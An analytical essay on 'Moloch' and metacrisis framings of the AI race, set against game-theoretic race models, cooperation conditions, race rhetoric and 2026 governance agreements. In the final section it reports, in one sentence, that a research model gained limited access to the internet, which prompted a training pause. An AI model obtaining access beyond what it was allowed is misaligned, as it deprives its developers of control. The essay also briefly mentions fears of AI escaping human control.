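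She also told Topol that a race would be good if it were easy to make powerful AI do what people want, because more competition would bring the benefits sooner. A race does harm if safety work takes time that a competitor can save by skipping it. This claim is more useful than "Moloch drives AI" because it is clear what would refute it.

Boeree gave her most detailed account of what sustains a trap in Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023). Cheating spreads, she said, when the prizes are large, the penalties are small and nobody can see what the others are doing. If an Olympic runner thinks that each of thirty rivals has a 5% chance of doping, and that they decide independently, the chance that at least one is doping is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and the runner may feel that the race is already unfair. With five rivals, the chance is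 about 23%. By this reasoning, a handful of leading AI developers should find it easier to trust one another than thirty runners would, though a single cheat could do far more damage. Boeree herself worried that the number of competitors was growing, from Google DeepMind alone to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well.

Boeree also admitted that some traps are weaker than they look. When she spoke out against beauty filters and stopped using them, she gained followers. An AI company might likewise win customers by being careful, which would make the incentive to hurry smaller than the theory predicts.

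Boeree continued to credit Alexander by name. She told Clearer Thinking that his essay had inspired her to start making videos, and Hear This Idea that he was the first to put Moloch into the terms of game theory. She names Schmachtenberger less often, so a listener could pick up much of his argument from her without learning that he exists. On Clearer Thinking she said only that she had "heard it be described as the generator function" of catastrophic risks, a phrase she had credited to him the year before. Her recommended reading for Hear This Idea includes her conversation with him. With Topol she named neither man, but she asked how to avoid ending up in "tyranny or self-terminating chaos". Those are Schmachtenberger's two bad attractors, and "self-terminating" is a word he often uses.

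### Hagens and the superorganism

In Hagens's account, households, companies and governments all try to increase their income, and earning more usually means using more energy, most of it from fossil fuels. Together they behave like one enormous animal searching for food, although nobody has decided that they should. He calls this the superorganism. Carey King, a research scientist at the University of Texas, uses the same word and idea in a book about the world economy. The website Resilience describes King's book and also carried Hagens's May 2023 conversation with Schmachtenberger, *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*.

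Hagens and Schmachtenberger had combined their theories in a series of conversations called *Bend Not Break*, which began with energy and went on to the causes of the metacrisis. Boeree linked to it from her own episode with Schmachtenberger. She also said on Hear This Idea that modern prosperity was a "carbon pulse", an expression Hagens often uses for the brief period in which people burn fuel that took millions of years to form. She didn't credit him, but the phrase is probably a sign that ideas were passing between her podcast and his.

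Hagens and Schmachtenberger's May 2023 conversation, also presented on organism.earth as *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), treats AI as a threat to the planet's stability as well as to people. AI companies could escape the trap Boeree describes if they trusted one another and took the time to make their systems safe. But the global economy, which Hagens calls a superorganism, could still use those safe, obedient systems to find more oil, open more mines and sell more goods. On Hagens's account, a safety agreement between developers would therefore not be enough, because it would not settle what the economy does with AI that works.

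But energy could also slow the race down. AI needs electricity, chips and metals, and if these become scarce or expensive, companies will have to build more slowly whether or not they trust one another. Or scarcity might set off a second race, for power stations and mines. Hagens's theory allows for both, so we can't tell from it alone whether ecological limits make an AI race safer or more dangerous.

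Hagens has since given more attention to the danger that AI might escape human control. In December 2025 he interviewed Nate Soares, co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on The Great Simplification (*TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript*, 2025). He compared Soares's warning to those about nuclear war and runaway heating, and called human extinction "arguably the widest boundary risk" of AI development, meaning the one with the most far-reaching consequences. Soares's argument does not depend on Hagens's ideas about energy and the superorganism, so Hagens was adding a separate worry rather than extending those ideas.

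### The wider circle

Boeree and Hagens belong to a loose network of podcasts and small organisations whose members often interview one another. Jim Rutt said on The Jim Rutt Show that he had followed Schmachtenberger's work for some time, and he later appeared on *Win-Win with Liv Boeree* to discuss whether capitalism had turned from a blessing into a curse. Rutt also co-founded Game B, a movement that aims to replace a society built on rivalry with one built mainly on cooperation. Boeree shares guests and vocabulary with this network but has not endorsed all of its plans. When Clearer Thinking's host asked her about Game B, she said it sounded good in principle but that she was no expert.

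In Britain, the YouTube channel Rebel Wisdom interviewed Schmachtenberger about how people make sense of conflicting information. The philosopher and chess grandmaster Jonathan Rowson co-founded Perspectiva, a charity that publishes essays on the metacrisis and gives more attention to its spiritual and psychological side than Schmachtenberger does. The notes to Boeree's Hear This Idea interview recommend *Governing the Commons*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom's study of communities that manage shared resources themselves. The book offers a way to challenge the gloomier versions of the theory.

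It is hard to say how many people these podcasts reach. The YouTube video of Boeree's conversation with Schmachtenberger has had at least 265,987 views, according to Win-Win with Liv Boeree. On Castbox, one of many podcast apps, her whole series had 3,890 plays after 56 episodes. Schmachtenberger had already spent more than four hours on Fridman's podcast in June 2021 (*Daniel Schmachtenberger*, 2021), so some of Boeree's viewers probably knew his argument. Adding up the figures for different shows would count many people more than once, and view counts don't measure how long people watched or whether they changed their minds.

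## How the framing compares with AI governance research

AI governance researchers, who study the policies, institutions and agreements that could make AI development safer, had a theory of races before Alexander wrote about Moloch. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled an AI race mathematically. Bostrom discussed races again in *Superintelligence* a year later, and Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for the field treated coordination failure as a central problem. Schmachtenberger cites *Superintelligence*, so at least some of the influence went from the researchers to him.

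AI governance researchers seem to have made little use of Schmachtenberger's ideas. In *Metacrisis as a framework for AI governance*, Wilberg reports that Schmachtenberger's theory "remains unexplored" in discussions of AI safety and governance. He found one recent post and one older discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk post, and only a few comments and references on LessWrong. Researchers may have listened to the podcasts without writing about them, but the people best placed to criticise Schmachtenberger have mostly not done so in public. The published criticism that bears on his argument is mainly about talk of AI races in general.

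### What metacrisis theory would add

Wilberg thinks the two sides already agree that AI is an especially serious risk, that it is one of several, and that failures to coordinate make them all worse. He would like governance researchers to pay more attention to how risks trigger one another, since trade, energy, government and communications all depend on one another. He admits the idea is not new to them. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* discusses how risks interact, and Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety treats societies as complex systems.

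Wilberg also wants the field to consider that civilisation itself may work against human values. Governance textbooks tend to assume that industrial society has brought progress on balance. Schmachtenberger disputes this in *Development in Progress*. He argues that people live longer without living better, and that the usual measures of progress leave out side effects such as new global risks. He may be right, but it is hard to name a decision about AI that regulators would make differently if they agreed with him.

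Wilberg's point about authoritarian control is more practical. Most policy work, he says, tries to prevent chaos by fixing the incentives of companies and states. Giving "equal attention" to the danger of a few people controlling everything would shift the field's priorities, for instance towards tools for collective decision-making like those Taiwan has tried. The models of AI races partly support this point, because their obvious remedies leave fewer actors in control of AI.

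### How the race model works

Armstrong and colleagues imagine *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

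A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows its own ability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

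The results change when teams know more. Here are the chances of disaster calculated from the formulas when *µ* = 2, which means the largest possible difference in ability is twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
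| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information is dangerous because it lets a team know when the race is close. If all teams' abilities are public, the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, though it can reduce it when teams know only their own abilities and ability matters a great deal.

These numbers are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the first AI settles everything and that no government intervenes. But it varies several things that Schmachtenberger treats as fixed. Two bitter rivals can end up perfectly safe if cutting corners on safety gains them little. Goodwill towards a rival also matters a lot, since halving the enmity between two fully informed teams cuts the risk from 42% to 23%. Schmachtenberger's doubts about good intentions are better founded when the intention is only to avoid disaster, because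 every team in the model already wants to avoid it and the risk remains.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a similar conclusion in a working paper summarised by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026). In their model, each company spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more companies enter the race. They favour policies that limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, and they see merit in a public AI project that puts safety first. Wilberg's concern applies to all of this advice. Merging has no political downside in the 2013 model, because the teams care only about disaster and about who wins. Anyone using such a model to design policy would have to add the danger of what the only remaining team might do.

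### When being careful pays

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked when competing companies would choose to be careful. Let *p* be the chance that a rival is careful. A company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is, *c* if only the rival is, and *d* if neither is. It should be careful when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. So cooperation becomes more likely if companies trust one another, gain a lot when everyone is careful, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by rushing alone, and expect to suffer if everyone rushes.

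They also asked why drug companies, which have strong reasons to reach the market first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulation, liability and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. This is a better reply to Schmachtenberger's pessimism about reform than Rutt's carbon tax, because it describes something that has worked. It may not apply to AI, since developers can move abroad and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

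In a simple example, two labs each earn 3 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the careful lab earns 1. Each lab would lose *L* in a disaster. The chance of a disaster is zero if both are careful, 15% if one rushes and 20% if both do, so each lab's expected payoff is its earnings minus *L* times that chance.

| | *L* = 5 | *L* = 10 | *L* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
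| Both careful | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One rushes | rusher 3.25, careful lab 0.25 | rusher 2.5, careful lab −0.5 | rusher 0.25, careful lab −2.75 |
| Both rush | 1 each | 0 each | −3 each |

At *L* = 5, a lab does better by rushing no matter what the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Alexander's lake is one with a thousand players. At *L* = 10, a lab does best by copying its rival. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will, as in Alexander's country of electric shocks. A lab at *L* = 10 does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. At *L* = 15, that threshold falls to about 17%, and above *L* = 20 a lab does better by being careful even if its rival is certain to rush.

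This example can test a claim Harris made on 8 January 2026, when he and Raskin discussed game theory with the political scientist Sonja Amadae in the Center for Humane Technology episode *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026). According to StationLM's transcript, Harris said *The Day After* had made the consequence of defection "negative infinity", and that cooperation becomes rational if everyone sees AI the same way.

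In the two-lab example he is right, and the loss doesn't have to be close to infinite. But a frightening film mainly raises *L*. An executive who agrees that extinction would be terrible but puts its chance at one in a million may still subtract very little. Also, if one unconvinced lab still sees *L* as 5, it will rush, and then a rival that sees *L* as 10 will rush too. Harris partly allowed for this by saying that the message has to reach everyone who makes the decisions.

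*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) gives more reason for doubt. In its model, several players decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology that they will use against one another. If recklessness brings a large competitive advantage, they remain very reckless even when they fear being wiped out much more than they value winning. This may be partly because players can choose to be only slightly less careful. In the two-lab example, rushing alone adds 15 percentage points of risk. If a lab could win the same prize by adding only one point, *L* would have to exceed 100 before it held back.

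Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that companies may keep racing even when they expect a loss from it, because a disaster would also hurt a company that had dropped out. The same is true in the example at *L* = 15, where two rushing labs each have an expected payoff of −1, but a lab that became careful alone would have an expected payoff of −1.25.

The title of RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes the gloomier view of the race. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the type of game depends on the chance of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance is enough to make the race an assurance game, and if doom is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The post's author thinks most heads of Western AI companies take the danger seriously enough to meet that condition. Both sides would then want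 to keep a treaty once they were sure of each other, and the hard part would be verification. A commenter on the post observed that an executive who hopes AI will cure ageing within their own lifetime might weigh the risk differently.

Amadae's solution is to be someone who cooperates if the other side does. In the example this can work even at *L* = 5, where rushing against a careful lab gains only 0.25. Suppose the people running a lab would feel a loss of 0.3 if they betrayed a careful rival. They would then prefer to be careful, but only if they were about 94% sure that the rival would be, so most of the work of building trust would remain.

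### Who benefits from the race

Talking about Moloch can make it sound as if nobody is responsible. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names people who promoted the idea of a race with China and describes what they wanted from it. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official concluded that he was making a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would let China take the lead.

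Schmachtenberger could fairly reply that his account has always included lobbyists, and that a new chief executive would face the same incentives as the old one. But a company's lobbying helps show whether it is trapped in the race or wants to continue. A trapped company has a reason to support a law that binds all its rivals, and Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation. A company that pays to defeat such a law either prefers the race or believes that the law wouldn't bind the rival it fears most. Opponents of SB 1047 could make the second argument, since California can't regulate every laboratory in China, but how far that excuses their opposition depends on what China is doing.

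Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has worried about talk of an AI race for years. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated race rhetoric as a danger in addition to any actual race. In The Wire China in 2025, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, and that its government was focused on getting industries to adopt AI. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. According to Transformer, China's main plan for AI adoption does not mention AGI. The publication also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

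The two-lab example shows how it could. At *L* = 10, a lab that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful will be careful too. If speeches and advertisements lower that estimate to 40%, the lab will rush, and its rival will have good reason to do the same. At *L* = 5, the speeches would make no difference. So the people most worried about race talk must believe the race is an assurance game, while someone who thinks it is a prisoner's dilemma can regard the talk as harmless description.

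The Center makes a similar complaint about game theory in *The World That Game Theory Built*, which calls it self-fulfilling to believe that anyone who refuses to play must lose. Harris and Raskin's rule in "The AI Dilemma" that no single racer can stop the race comes close to that belief. But they described the race to ask for an agreement, and people can hardly negotiate an end to a race without mentioning it. Much of the argument is also consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence. They accept that American companies are racing one another, and Transformer reports that the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want AGI. The criticism applies most to treating two governments like two fish farmers.

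### Communities that escaped

Alexander's owners cannot keep their pact, but many real communities have kept similar agreements, and Elinor Ostrom collected examples in *Governing the Commons*. Fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. They needed no inspectors, because anyone who found a neighbour in their spot knew who was cheating. Villagers in Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, let each household graze only as many cows on the common pasture as it could feed through the winter.

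Ostrom found that in arrangements that lasted, members tended to make their own rules, watch one another, and punish first offences lightly and later ones more heavily. These communities avoided chaos without a Gardener, which makes them small working versions of the third attractor. They are good evidence against the view that only a ruler can end a multipolar trap.

Ostrom's findings are a weaker guide to AI. The villagers she studied expected to live beside one another for generations, and they could see how many cows their neighbours grazed. A company can hide a training run, and a light punishment for a first offence is no use if that offence is a catastrophe. Ostrom also described communities that failed to manage their shared resources. Still, outside inspectors could supply some of the monitoring that fishers did in the course of their work.

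### What would count against the theory

Wilberg concedes that metacrisis writers rarely discuss specific policies in detail. Askell and colleagues recommend joint research on safety, more outside oversight, and rewards for meeting standards, and they say which of their five conditions each one would improve. A broad theory can still help readers notice what narrower work leaves out, as it does with mergers, but anyone who wants to know what a regulator should do next will learn more from the narrower work.

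Schmachtenberger's framing is also hard to disprove. If countries fail to agree on AI, that fits the attractor of chaos, while a strictly enforced agreement fits oppression, and an agreement with proper checks counts as the start of the third attractor. His defenders can reply that he offers a way of looking at problems, not a forecast. But he does make some claims that events could contradict, including that a company can't slow down alone and that states won't bind themselves while rivals remain free.

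### The pauses and agreements of 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (Axios, August 2026) had already reported a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. So a leading developer can stop alone, at least briefly. But the September pause lasted only eleven days, and the danger had appeared inside OpenAI's own systems, so the company had its own reasons to deal with it. This doesn't show whether OpenAI would stop for six months, or for a risk that fell mainly on other people.

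The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, dates from 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These rivals have accepted the same obligation with the same deadline, and auditors could give them some of the assurance that the two labs lack. But the Accord does not oblige anyone to slow down, so a company could satisfy its auditor and still race as hard as before.

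Askell and colleagues compare two earlier voluntary schemes, the American nuclear industry's inspection body and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear body has done better, possibly because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose penalties. It is too early to know which scheme the Accord will resemble.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Schmachtenberger would expect such an agreement, with weak promises and the most powerful states missing.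 But OpenAI and Anthropic signed although Google did not, so a rival's absence did not stop them from making a promise that required little of them. Google and Meta have accepted the White House's deadlines, and fear of falling behind is only one possible reason for staying out of the French agreement.
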